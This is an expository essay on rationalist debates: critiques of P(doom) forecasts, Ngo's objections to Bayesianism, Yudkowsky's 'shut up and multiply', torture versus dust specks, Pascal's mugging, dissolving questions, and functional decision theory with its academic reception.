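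People often trust forecasters because of their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this won't work for very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident of telling the two apart with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. It takes so many because calling a one-in-a-million event 1% likely adds only about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, which is tiny compared with the variation that luck causes in the rest of the forecasts.

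Their conclusion that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks is too strong. It holds for total scores on a mixed set of questions, but one could look at the 1% forecasts separately. If a forecaster correctly gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and there is only about a 5% chance that none will. If the real probability of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will. A few hundred suitable questions would therefore expose the overestimate. Their other objection still stands, because someone who has shown good judgement about 300 rare events in politics or finance may still have no idea about superintelligence.

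Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. These sources of bias are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure how large any of them is. They acknowledge that there are also reasons the figures could be too low, but they find these less persuasive and leave them aside because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictive policies.

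Narayanan and Kapoor also object to false precision, saying that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers on the Good Judgment study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that in geopolitical forecasting vague words lose information. Nobody has shown that the same is true of forecasts about extinction. A published number can also become an anchor for later ones. Some tournaments reward people for predicting each other's forecasts because the real outcome is too far off. Narayanan and Kapoor expect future participants to start from the last published median and adjust it slightly, so the figures might converge without anyone having learned anything.

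Hickman replies that the critics make forecasts too, but in words instead of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and they want policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean. This is a fair reply, because if no estimate of the risk is reliable, it is hard to see how the critics can be confident about which policies would raise it.

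Hickman cites the Russian invasion of Ukraine as evidence that numbers help with unusual events. Metaculus opened a question on the invasion on 11 December 2021. Its forecasters together put the probability at 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. Anyone following the forecasts would have seen the danger growing, which was hard to see from the newspapers. But even the January forecast would have a Brier score of 0.30, worse than a forecast of 50%. This is also a single case, and the forecasters had troop movements to watch and only weeks to wait.

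On balance, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare P(doom) shouldn't decide a law. They do see a use for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, whose outcomes arrive soon enough to check. Hickman adds that we should put less trust in people who are repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves when they dismiss it as hype. This is a reasonable use of a track record, although someone can be right about the pace of progress and wrong about whether it ends in disaster.

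### Ngo's case against Bayesianism

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, goes further than the earlier objections and rejects part of the underlying theory. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), he argues that credences apply to claims that are either true or false, while most of people's understanding of the world consists of models that are partly true.

Ngo's example is the shape of the Earth. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and it is exactly true that every point on a sphere's surface is the same distance from the centre. Together, they imply that every point on the Earth's surface is the same distance from its centre, which would mean there were no mountains. A valid argument can't reach a false conclusion from premises that are entirely true, but it can from premises that are only roughly true. Ngo would rather judge the model as a whole, and say that a spherical Earth is closer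 to the truth than a flat one and is good for astronomy but useless for choosing where to ski.

Ngo also thinks that Bayesianism leaves out most of the work of finding a good theory. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, where one bit rules out half of the possibilities. This suits a question such as whether a stranger is called Mark, but not the search for a theory that unites quantum physics with general relativity. If everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed even one bit, he says, physicists would have found the theory long ago. They haven't, because the hard part is inventing a good theory, and Bayes's theorem only helps to choose between existing ones.

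In the comments, one critic argued that partial truth is the wrong way to handle imprecise claims. If someone says a shop is "500 metres away", the critic said, it is more useful to ask how far off the figure might be than how true it is. If a word is ambiguous, a Bayesian can treat its meaning as another uncertainty. Ngo responded with the example of someone claiming that "humanity will be extinct in 100 years". It is unclear whether this would be true if our descendants had engineered themselves into a new species or uploaded their minds to computers. The speaker had probably never considered these cases, so Ngo thinks there is no hidden meaning to be uncertain about.

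Forecasters get round this problem by specifying what would count as the event happening. This makes a question scorable, but it can also make it uninteresting. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it mattered little, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

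Ngo's alternative is much less developed than the theory he attacks. He admits that he can't define a degree of truth, and he still values Bayesianism for bets and prediction markets, where people have already listed the possibilities and exactly one of them will happen. His essay weakens the case for being confident in a P(doom), but it doesn't show that giving one is meaningless. He thinks nobody should be very confident about a complex subject that nobody can model well, such as superintelligence. He also complains that public discussion rarely separates credences based on a detailed model from those based on vague speculation, since both look the same when written as percentages.

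## "Shut up and multiply": calculation over moral feeling

Suppose you can either save 400 people for certain or take a gamble with a 90% chance of saving 500 people and a 10% chance of saving nobody. In *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky says most people choose to save the 400, and he calls this foolish. The gamble saves 450 people on average (0.9 × 500), 50 more than the safe option.

He then describes the same choice in terms of deaths. Either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 do. Most people now take the gamble, although only the wording has changed. This wording can also make people favor the gamble too much. Yudkowsky imagines someone declaring that it would be worth taking even with a 75% chance of success, but it would then save only 375 people on average, fewer than the 400 saved by the safe option.

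Yudkowsky tells anyone who finds such arithmetic cold-blooded to "shut up and multiply". He means it for ordinary decisions too, such as whether to raise $700,000 for one bone marrow transplant or spend the money on mosquito nets and save some 200 children from malaria. He also tells an unsourced story about a government agency that rejected a report recommending a cost-effective way to save lives, saying nobody could put a dollar value on human life, and then didn't adopt the measure.

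LessWrong's own definition is milder than the slogan. In the site's wiki entry, *Shut Up and Multiply*, Yudkowsky, Vladimir_Nesov and colleagues describe a skill for cases where you can tell that your intuitions have probably gone wrong and the calculation hasn't. If you can't tell, they suggest you "do the math, then go with your gut" until you have more experience.

### Do lives add up?

The reversal shows that people are inconsistent, but not which of their two choices is the mistake. Someone could take the safe option under both descriptions. Suppose they give 100 points to saving 500 people and 91 points to saving 400. A 90% chance of saving the 500 is then worth 90 points to them, so they save the 400 however the question is worded. Yudkowsky has to assume that each extra life saved is worth as much as the one before to show that they are wrong.

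He defends that premise in *One Life Against the World*. Two deaf children are asleep on a railway line as a train approaches. A bystander drags one of them clear, then stops to drink a Diet Pepsi, reasoning that saving one life is an unimaginably good deed. Yudkowsky concludes that two lives are worth twice as much as one and that we have a duty to save as many as we can. He says that anyone who knowingly saves one life when they could have saved two is as damned as a murderer.

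The story is good evidence that the second child matters, but weaker evidence that two lives are worth exactly twice as much as one. Other moral views also condemn the bystander, because he neglected a duty to rescue people and because he is callous.

Yudkowsky makes a better argument in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, that the value of saving someone here shouldn't depend on how many people are alive elsewhere. If each additional life were worth less than the last, we would have to decide where to start counting. If we started from the billions of people already alive, a few hundred more would barely change the value of the next life, so multiplying would be very nearly right. It could still go wrong if the 500 were the last people on Earth, since the gamble would carry a 10% risk of ending humanity.

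Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, raised a different doubt in 2014, in a *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*. Muehlhauser was running MIRI at the time. Karnofsky compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it. He was sure he wanted the dirt gone, but much less sure how much better a bigger painting would be. He thought an astronomically large happy civilisation might be only three times as valuable as a happy civilisation of seven billion. Yudkowsky objected that helping people live longer also makes the painting bigger, which most of us favour. But he admitted he often suspects that he cares about average rather than total welfare. Karnofsky's doubt is about creating new people, so it doesn't affect the choice between 400 and 500. It matters much more for arguments that count all the people who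 might ever live.

### Is scope insensitivity a mistake?

In one experiment, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Yudkowsky reports in *Scope Insensitivity* that the groups answered $80, $78 and $88, which is 4 cents a bird for the smallest number and less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest. He argues that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel.

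He also describes an Israeli study in which people gave much more towards treating one sick child than towards treating a group of eight that included the child, although treating all eight cost the same. Yudkowsky finds it simpler to say that the brain can't multiply by eight than to conclude that a child's recovery matters less when other children recover too. There are over a billion other children in the world, so on the second view it's hard to see why helping this one should matter much either.

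That is convincing for the eight children, because helping all eight includes helping the one. The bird study is weaker evidence. Each group of participants saw only one number, so nobody said that 2,000 birds were worth as much as 200,000. Some people may also have been naming a reasonable donation to wildlife, not putting a price on the birds.

Even if scope insensitivity is an error, it isn't obvious how to correct it. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on LessWrong, made this point in a 2010 post called "Shut Up and Divide?" Dai had no interest in the murder case against Amanda Knox, which fascinated others on the site. Yudkowsky had multiplied his concern for one person by the number of people in the world. Dai instead divided a limited concern for humanity as a whole by that number, and concluded that it made no sense to care much about a random stranger.

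The bird study can illustrate both corrections. If saving 2,000 birds is worth $80, multiplying makes saving 200,000 worth $8,000. If saving 200,000 is worth $88, dividing makes saving 2,000 worth only 88 cents. Both answers are consistent, and although Dai thought that multiplying and dividing couldn't both be right, he found it hard to justify choosing one over the other. Dai also asked whether we should just keep our scope insensitivity, as we keep our boredom. Nobody considers it an arithmetical error to enjoy a film less on the tenth viewing.

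One reply is that our feelings about a single person in front of us are more reliable than our feelings about a million people we will never meet, so we should start from the single person. This is plausible and favours multiplying, but it is also a judgement about which feelings to trust, which leads to an objection Yudkowsky had already faced.

### Gowder's charge

Paul Gowder, an early critic, pointed out that Yudkowsky's position depends on intuitions as much as his opponents' does, and that Yudkowsky had given no argument for those intuitions. Yudkowsky accepted that he was relying on intuitions, but replied that ethics has nothing else to argue from, and that removing all of a person's intuitions would leave you with a rock. He aims to correct our specific reactions using the more general intuitions we have after reflection.

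He also separates intuitions about where we want to go from intuitions about how to get there, and thinks psychologists have mainly discredited the second kind. Working out how to reach a chosen outcome is arithmetic, which people are bad at. For example, someone with $100 who would rather save 50,000 lives than 25,000 should spend it all on one project that saves 50,000 people, not put $20 into each of five projects that save 5,000 each.

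This is a good reply about probabilities, which help us work out how to reach our goals. It is weaker support for the claim, which Yudkowsky says he accepts, that two separate harms are exactly twice as bad as one. That claim is about what we should want, so experiments showing that people handle numbers badly can't establish it.

Yudkowsky also argues that people who won't multiply end up with preferences that others can exploit. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with but less money. Philosophers call this a money pump. Many criticisms of Dutch books apply here too, since a person can stop trading. Money pumps also work only on inconsistent preferences. The person who gives 91 points to saving 400 people has consistent preferences, so the threat of exploitation gives them no reason to change their mind.

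### Torture and dust specks

In *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (October 2007), Yudkowsky asked readers to choose between 50 years of torture for one person and a speck of dust in the eye for each of 3^^^3 people, a number too large to imagine. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of 3 that is 7.6 trillion levels high. He stipulated that the specks would have no further effects, such as car crashes.

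Most people choose the specks, while Yudkowsky chooses the torture. The argument for his choice starts by comparing 50 years of torture for one person with the same torture, one second shorter, for each of a googol people (1 followed by 100 zeros). The second option is surely worse. Each further step makes the harm slightly milder and multiplies the number of people by another googol. If every step makes the outcome worse, then the dust specks at the end are worse than the original torture. Anyone who agrees with every step but still prefers the specks to the torture has circular preferences.

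Yudkowsky rejects the natural objection, which denies one of the steps by saying that some harms are too trivial ever to add up to torture. He argues that trivial harms would then never affect any decision, because nearly everything we do slightly changes the chance of something terrible. Yet people accept such small risks when they drive an extra mile to save $10 or sneeze without calling a doctor. He holds that for any two harms, a small enough chance of the worse one is better than the certainty of the milder one.

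That principle supports another argument for choosing torture. If each of the 3^^^3 people had to choose between a speck and a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of torture, they should all choose the chance of torture, which is far smaller than the risks they take by leaving the house. If they all did, we should expect about one of them to be tortured. A critic can still object that taking a tiny risk yourself is different from sentencing a particular person to 50 years of agony.

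The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends Yudkowsky's answer in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* against Émile Torres and other critics who treat the example as an embarrassment for utilitarians. A commenter on the essay objected that suffering exists only in individual minds, so a trillion specks in a trillion eyes never combine into one large pain. This is true, but no single mind suffers two people's torture either, and torturing two people is clearly worse than torturing one. The critic has to say that the number of victims matters when comparing similar harms but not when comparing very different ones. Numbers would then have to stop mattering somewhere between torture and specks, and it's difficult to say where.

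Karnofsky is more dismissive. When a thought experiment shows that two of his judgements conflict, he often keeps both, and he is especially unmoved by exotic cases. That seems reasonable when the case involves 3^^^3 people, because the intuition that small harms always add up is as untested at that scale as the intuition it is supposed to overrule. Yudkowsky and colleagues concede that this use of the slogan has been contentious, and the case for buying mosquito nets doesn't depend on it.

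### Pascal's mugging

If lives never lose value as they add up, a big enough promise can outweigh any amount of doubt. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's version of the story, in which a man who says he has magical powers offers Pascal 10^18 days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10^16 chance that the man is telling the truth, so the expected gain is 100 days. He values the wallet at only one day, so he hands it over. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have made up for it by promising more days.

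Yudkowsky doesn't think Pascal should pay. In 2014 he said he had invented the term "Pascal's mugging" "not as something that you ought to do". But he doesn't want to ignore small probabilities. He imagines a ticket that pays you a dollar and has a one in 100,000 chance of costing someone else a million dollars. Each ticket costs other people $10 on average, and altruists who ignored small risks would buy them all.

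He discussed a possible compromise, based on Bostrom's work on "parliamentary" decision-making. Each view you find plausible gets influence in proportion to its probability, and the decision is negotiated among them. The mugger's story would then have almost no influence, however much he promised. Yudkowsky thought this would resist muggings but might go badly if everyone did it. Karnofsky thought it would go better than the alternative, because a person who always follows the view with the biggest number can more easily justify stealing money and giving it to charity. He would base decisions on large numbers when he understood where they came from, but not when they were wild guesses.

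Later philosophers disagree about the problem. Bradley Monton argues that we should disregard probabilities below some threshold, while Hayden Wilkinson defends accepting the result of the calculation, whatever it is. Russell asks whether Pascal could protect himself by allowing for his own mistakes.

In Russell's simplest model, half of all muggers have a 1 in 10^16 chance of being honest and the other half have a 1 in 10^20 chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart. Whatever he guesses, the true chance averages about 1 in 2 × 10^16. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and promises just enough to make the deal look worth 1.5 days. If Pascal guesses the higher chance, the deal is really worth about 0.75 days, and he should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the deal is worth about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to trust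 only the muggers who seem least trustworthy, which he admits is bizarre.

Russell also gives a reason to expect people to overestimate very small probabilities. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 10^15, and your guesses are equally likely to be ten times too high, correct, or ten times too low. They will average 3.7 times the true value, because the high guesses add more than the low ones subtract. Someone comparing mosquito nets with a speculative project that might help far more people should therefore usually lower their estimate of the project's value. But any such discount is finite, so a mugger can always offer enough to outweigh it. Pascal could escape by deciding that extra days of happy life eventually stop adding value, but then he would have to give up the premise that each additional life is worth as much as the last.

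### Ends and means

In the book, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* follows *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* and tells readers when to distrust their calculations. Yudkowsky says he thinks of himself as running on "hostile hardware". Revolutionaries start out believing they are better than the corrupt people in power, and then power corrupts them too. They don't plan this, but have inherited the tendency from ancestors who benefited from behaving the same way. More generally, people can sincerely believe they are acting for the good of others when their actions mostly benefit themselves. Yudkowsky says he doesn't rob banks to fund his altruistic projects. A LessWrong summary of the post concludes that there may be consequentialist reasons for humans not to reason in an explicitly consequentialist way.

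The reasoning is similar to that in the mammogram problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking a serious moral rule is for the best in one case in 1,000. Suppose also that people always recognise those cases, but talk themselves into breaking the rule in 5% of the others. Then someone who feels sure that they should break it is right only about 2% of the time. They would do better to keep the rule, even when they can't find the flaw in their argument for breaking it.

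This is a sensible restraint, but it depends on people noticing when it applies. Exaggerating a risk to raise money for a good cause is harder to recognise as such a case than robbing a bank, and the people who deceive themselves most thoroughly are the least likely to check. One reader thought it suspicious that the limits Yudkowsky set himself because of his own unreliability matched conventional law and morality so closely. Another objected that the words "Among Humans" leave open the possibility that an AI could safely reason this way, and pointed out that corrupted humans would be writing the AI's code.

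### Choosing to work on AI risk

The 2014 conversation shows how people applied multiplication to AI. Karnofsky said that when he used to explain why he disagreed with MIRI's strategy, the other person would say "yeah, but if there's even a chance…", and that always ended the discussion. People told him to read Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste", which argues that the future could contain so many lives that reducing existential risk should take priority. He also complained that people in the community went from having no idea whether something would happen to giving it at least a one in a thousand chance.

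Yudkowsky agreed that this was bad reasoning, and said he had asked one person to stop making low-probability arguments. But Muehlhauser had found a LessWrong comment from someone who donated to MIRI because of this kind of reasoning, in a rough calculation that Salamon presented at a 2009 conference. By 2014, Salamon no longer thought the calculation was robust.

Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he thought of AI as "a mainline, greater than 50 percent chunk of probability", so his own case for working on it doesn't rely on a small probability. Less worried people can make the case without tiny probabilities too. With about 8 billion people alive, the median AI expert's 3% estimate from the late-2022 tournament means an expected 240 million deaths, before counting future generations. One can doubt the 3%, but it is far larger than Pascal's 1 in 10^16.

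Multiplying stakes by probability doesn't tell you where to give or what to work on, since an important cause may already have all the money it can use. Even if each additional life matters as much as the last, each additional dollar does less good. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky agreed on this, and Karnofsky's main complaint about "Astronomical Waste" was that it didn't address whether existential risk was neglected. After a MIRI fundraiser did better than one for CFAR, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the next dollar would do more good at CFAR. At the time, he guessed that AI research could make good use of only about $10 million a year. Alignment researchers have used the same marginal reasoning to choose jobs, and Richard Ngo has since alleged that this reasoning helped speed up AI.

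It also brings back some of the worry about small probabilities. Even if disaster is likely, the chance that one researcher's career will prevent it may be tiny. A one in a million chance of saving 8 billion people saves 8,000 lives on average, far more than most people could expect to save in any other job. People wear seatbelts because of risks of about one in a million, so the chance isn't absurdly small. But engineers can estimate what a seatbelt does from records of past crashes, while someone deciding whether to become an alignment researcher has no such records to work from. If their guess is a thousand times too high, the career would save eight lives on average instead of 8,000.

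## Dissolving questions, and the low opinion of academic philosophy

Dissolving a question, in Yudkowsky's sense, means explaining what in the mind makes it seem like a real question, in enough detail that nobody still feels a need to answer it. He described the method in March 2008 in *Dissolving the Question*, where he complained that philosophers have a dangerous instinct to answer whatever question they are given.

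### The tree and free will

His main example is the puzzle about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person says yes, because the tree makes the air vibrate. Another says no, because nobody has the experience of hearing it. They agree that the air vibrated and that nobody heard anything, so no experiment could settle the argument, but it still feels as if one of them must be right.

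Yudkowsky explains this feeling with a simplified neural network. In it, the mind has a unit for each feature of a sound, such as vibrating air or someone hearing it, and connects them all to a central unit for "sound". Linking five features through a central unit takes five connections, while linking them directly to each other takes ten. This works well as long as the features occur together, but in the forest the air vibrates and no one hears it. The mind knows the value of every feature, yet the central unit is still neither on nor off, and from the inside that feels like an unanswered question. But the central unit is only a shortcut, and there is no further fact about the forest for it to represent.

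Someone could instead define "sound" as vibration, which would settle how to use the word but not explain why people argued. They could also point out that both sides expect to observe the same things, and call the question meaningless. Yudkowsky thinks this is correct about the tree but incomplete, because it doesn't explain the mistake. He is equally unimpressed by stories about why a mistaken belief might have helped our ancestors survive, since they don't show how the brain produces the belief.

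He then set free will as homework. Readers were to work out what kind of mental process would lead people to argue about whether they have it, without joining the argument themselves. Three months later, in *Thou Art Physics* (2008), he argued that people are made of physics, so their thinking about what to do is one of the ways physics determines the future. Part of the mistake, he wrote, is that people who hear that physics determines the future tend to picture themselves and physics as rival causes, so there seems to be nothing left for them to decide.

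That leaves the feeling that several options are open when only one of them will happen, which a chess program helps to explain. The program might have 30 legal moves and code that determines which one it will choose. To select that move, it has to work out what would follow from the different moves, and until then it must treat them all as possible. A mind that worked like this and could watch itself choosing would probably say that it could have made any of the 30 moves.

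This goes a long way towards dissolving the puzzle of how anyone can choose in a deterministic world. It leaves unanswered whether people deserve punishment for choices that physics determined, and that question is one of the main reasons people care about free will.

Yudkowsky judges success by whether people still feel confused, but he admits that they can feel finished when they aren't. Checking whether the explanation fits other cases is more informative. The account of the tree does, because it implies that people will argue over a word whenever features that usually occur together don't. People disagree about whether viruses are alive for much the same reason.

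### Philosophers who were already doing this

Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued decades earlier that many philosophical problems arise because language misleads us. In his later work, he recommended looking at how people ordinarily use the words, and rejected explanatory theories. Yudkowsky wants such a theory, preferably one detailed enough to draw as a flowchart.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is much closer to Yudkowsky. Dennett treated what people say about their own consciousness as data, and tried to explain why they say it without assuming that it is true. Yudkowsky has said that Dennett seems to be attempting the same sort of thing. Some philosophers who think consciousness is physical use another version of this method. They try to explain why consciousness seems not to be physical by pointing to the special concepts we use to think about our own experiences. David Chalmers, a leading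 philosopher of mind, argued in 2006 that this strategy was bound to fail, and Carruthers and Veillet's *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* defends it against his argument. Academic philosophers were therefore already using a method like Yudkowsky's and arguing about its limits.

Muehlhauser knew about much of this work. He wrote *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011) just after a long debate with Yudkowsky in which he defended the usefulness of mainstream philosophy, but he says in it that his view of the field is probably closer to Yudkowsky's than to that of many, perhaps most, LessWrong readers. He makes a partial exception for naturalists in the tradition of W. V. O. Quine, who treated philosophy as continuous with science. He says many of them already understand that intuitions come from processes in the brain and that some questions need dissolving.

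He complains that even the naturalists produce too little of value, that they spend their time reinterpreting Hume or finding new ways to argue that people are made of atoms, and that few of them have trained in cognitive science or AI. He thinks working in AI keeps people honest because nobody can write a confused concept in a programming language. He praises Dennett and Bostrom, but says he filters out the 95% of philosophy that isn't useful to him. In *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy* (2013), he guesses that 99% of philosophy is "crap", compared with 88% of physics. These figures are more jokes than estimates, but he goes on to claim that almost all philosophy is useless for working out what is true.

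Muehlhauser also proposed retraining philosophers. Students would start with probability, logic, the theory of computation, physics and the psychology of reasoning, then turn to the big questions. They would read Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, and Kahneman before Plato and Kant. One philosopher replied that their graduate training had been much like this. Muehlhauser said that was unusual, and pointed out that their supervisor had helped to write the work on causation that Pearl built on. This supports his point that the training was unusual, but it also shows that philosophers had contributed to one of the achievements he wanted them to study. Muehlhauser says in his essay that Pearl drew on earlier philosophical accounts of causation.

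Muehlhauser wanted rationalists to cite earlier work and use standard terms, and he wished Yudkowsky would. A commenter whom other readers identified as Chalmers thought it healthy for LessWrong to mostly ignore professional philosophy, because people working in isolation sometimes find new ideas. But he wanted philosophers to benefit from those ideas. He had sent Yudkowsky's long paper on decision theory to five of the world's leading decision theorists, and those who replied had clearly not understood its main idea, which he blamed on the writing because the readers were such experts.

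### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is where Yudkowsky and his colleagues have done the most to offer philosophers a theory they developed themselves, so it is a good test of whether working largely outside academic philosophy helped them.

The central puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares give a version in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Someone who predicts these choices with 99% accuracy has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if they expected you to take only that box.

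People who take one box get $990,000 on average, while people who take both average $11,000, which is the certain $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million. Under evidential decision theory, you choose the action that would be the best news about what you will get, so you take one box. Under causal decision theory, you consider only what your action causes. Your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever is there, so you take both.

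The smoking lesion problem makes evidential decision theory look worse. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also causes cancer. Of the people who have the lesion, 99% get cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion, so evidential decision theory says to avoid it. Causal decision theory says you might as well smoke if you enjoy it, since giving up won't remove the lesion.

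Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, want to take one box and also smoke. Their functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and the right output is the one that would lead to the best result. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor has a model of how you decide, so if your reasoning leads to one box, the model's will too. The lesion involves no such model, so your reasoning about whether to smoke doesn't affect whether you have it.

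| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Take both boxes | Smoke | Defect |
| Evidential decision theory | Take one box | Don't smoke | Cooperate |
| Functional decision theory | Take one box | Smoke | Cooperate |

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good argument that the first two problems are different. Before the prediction, a follower of causal decision theory would sign a contract to take only one box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill it, but would not sign a contract not to smoke, because that wouldn't protect them from cancer. A follower of FDT gets the benefit of the first contract without having to sign it.

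### How philosophers received the theory

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he says he recommended letting Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit it after major revisions. The paper had already been through one round of revisions, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz thought it made a significant point and could probably have been published eventually, but he also thought it was unclear, contained mistakes and failed to mention similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. The public version does cite Gauthier. *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals, accepted a related paper by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, "Cheating Death in Damascus", according to MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019). Academic philosophy was open to these ideas, at least when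 someone presented them in a form that philosophers could follow.

Schwarz also thinks FDT is wrong. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you, and almost never targets people who would refuse to pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option, and you should obviously pay.

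Both sides can say their policy does better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ruin would cost you $1 million and that the blackmailer wrongly targets one refuser in a billion. Refusers then lose a tenth of a cent on average, while people who pay lose about $1. But anyone who receives the demand is $999,999 better off paying. One of Schwarz's readers argued that FDT wins because such unlucky refusers are rare. Schwarz agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to judge a theory by how well it handles each problem, however the problem arose.

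Schwarz's other example is harder to answer by appealing to average outcomes. Someone knows that having children would make them miserable, but believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, this person would probably never have been born, and they would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. Following it gives them a worse life than someone who follows causal decision theory, and Schwarz sees no meaningful average on which the FDT follower does better.

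William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, gives a more extreme case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two boxes. You can see that the left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there after predicting that you would take the right box. Under FDT, you should take the left box, because people who would do so save $100 and almost never find a bomb in it. MacAskill thinks that when you know exactly what each choice will bring, any acceptable theory must recommend the better outcome.

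Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, replied that a decision problem should include an account of how people come to face it, and that choosing left is the better policy across everyone the predictor might put in front of the boxes. Another commenter pointed out that the answer depends on what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If it saw an empty left box and went left, then the bomb in front of you proves that the predictor made a mistake, and a related theory also supports going right. These replies explain why the recommendation makes sense as a policy, but they give a person looking at the bomb little reason to follow it.

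MacAskill also argues that FDT's recommendations are often unclear. A predictor might know only that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. It has no model of your reasoning, so FDT would seem to recommend taking both boxes, even though the prediction is better than chance. MacAskill also imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on what people in that country mean by a minus sign. If there is no fact about which algorithm a physical object is running, FDT can't determine whether the predictor is running yours.

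The theory also requires supposing that a mathematical function gave a different output, which is a problem because, as Schwarz points out, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the box contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no full account of such suppositions. Demski said the theory was partly vague by design, to cover a family of similar theories, and that its rivals have related problems when applied to computer programs. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which is sympathetic to the theory, still calls the lack of any method for detecting these dependencies from data the theory's biggest open problem. LessWrong writers were still arguing about the theory in the summer of 2026.

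FDT answers Newcomb's problem but doesn't dissolve it, and much of the original confusion reappears in the question of when two things are running the same algorithm. MacAskill comes closer to dissolving it by separating the question of which action is best now from the question of what sort of person it is best to be, which the debate tends to mix up. Under causal decision theory, you can be right to take both boxes even though, before the prediction, you should have become someone who takes one. But someone who accepts this may still wonder which answer to act on, so some of the puzzle remains.

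### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that has no conscious experience. It says "ouch" when it stubs its toe, but feels nothing. If a whole world of zombies is possible, then the physical facts don't guarantee that anyone is conscious, so consciousness must be something more than physical. Chalmers is the best-known defender of this argument.

Yudkowsky attacked David Chalmers's zombie argument in April 2008 in *Zombies! Zombies?*. The argument imagines a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness. When someone in our world notices their own awareness and says "I am aware", their zombie counterpart says the same words, because every atom moves in the same way. The zombie Chalmers even writes the same books about consciousness. If so, Yudkowsky argued, consciousness can't be what makes the real Chalmers write them, and it would be a miracle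 if the books happened to be right. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in the comments that a law of nature could link experiences to brain states, which would make the match no more miraculous than the values of the physical constants. He also said that Yudkowsky had shown the zombie world to be strange but hadn't found a contradiction in it.

Chalmers also left a comment, saying that Yudkowsky had argued against epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects, and that one can believe zombies are possible without accepting epiphenomenalism. A review of Chalmers's *The Character of Consciousness* lists three alternatives to materialism: epiphenomenalism; interactionism, on which a non-physical consciousness affects the physical world; and a kind of monism, on which consciousness is part of the underlying nature of matter. Chalmers said he certainly didn't prefer epiphenomenalism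 to the other two.

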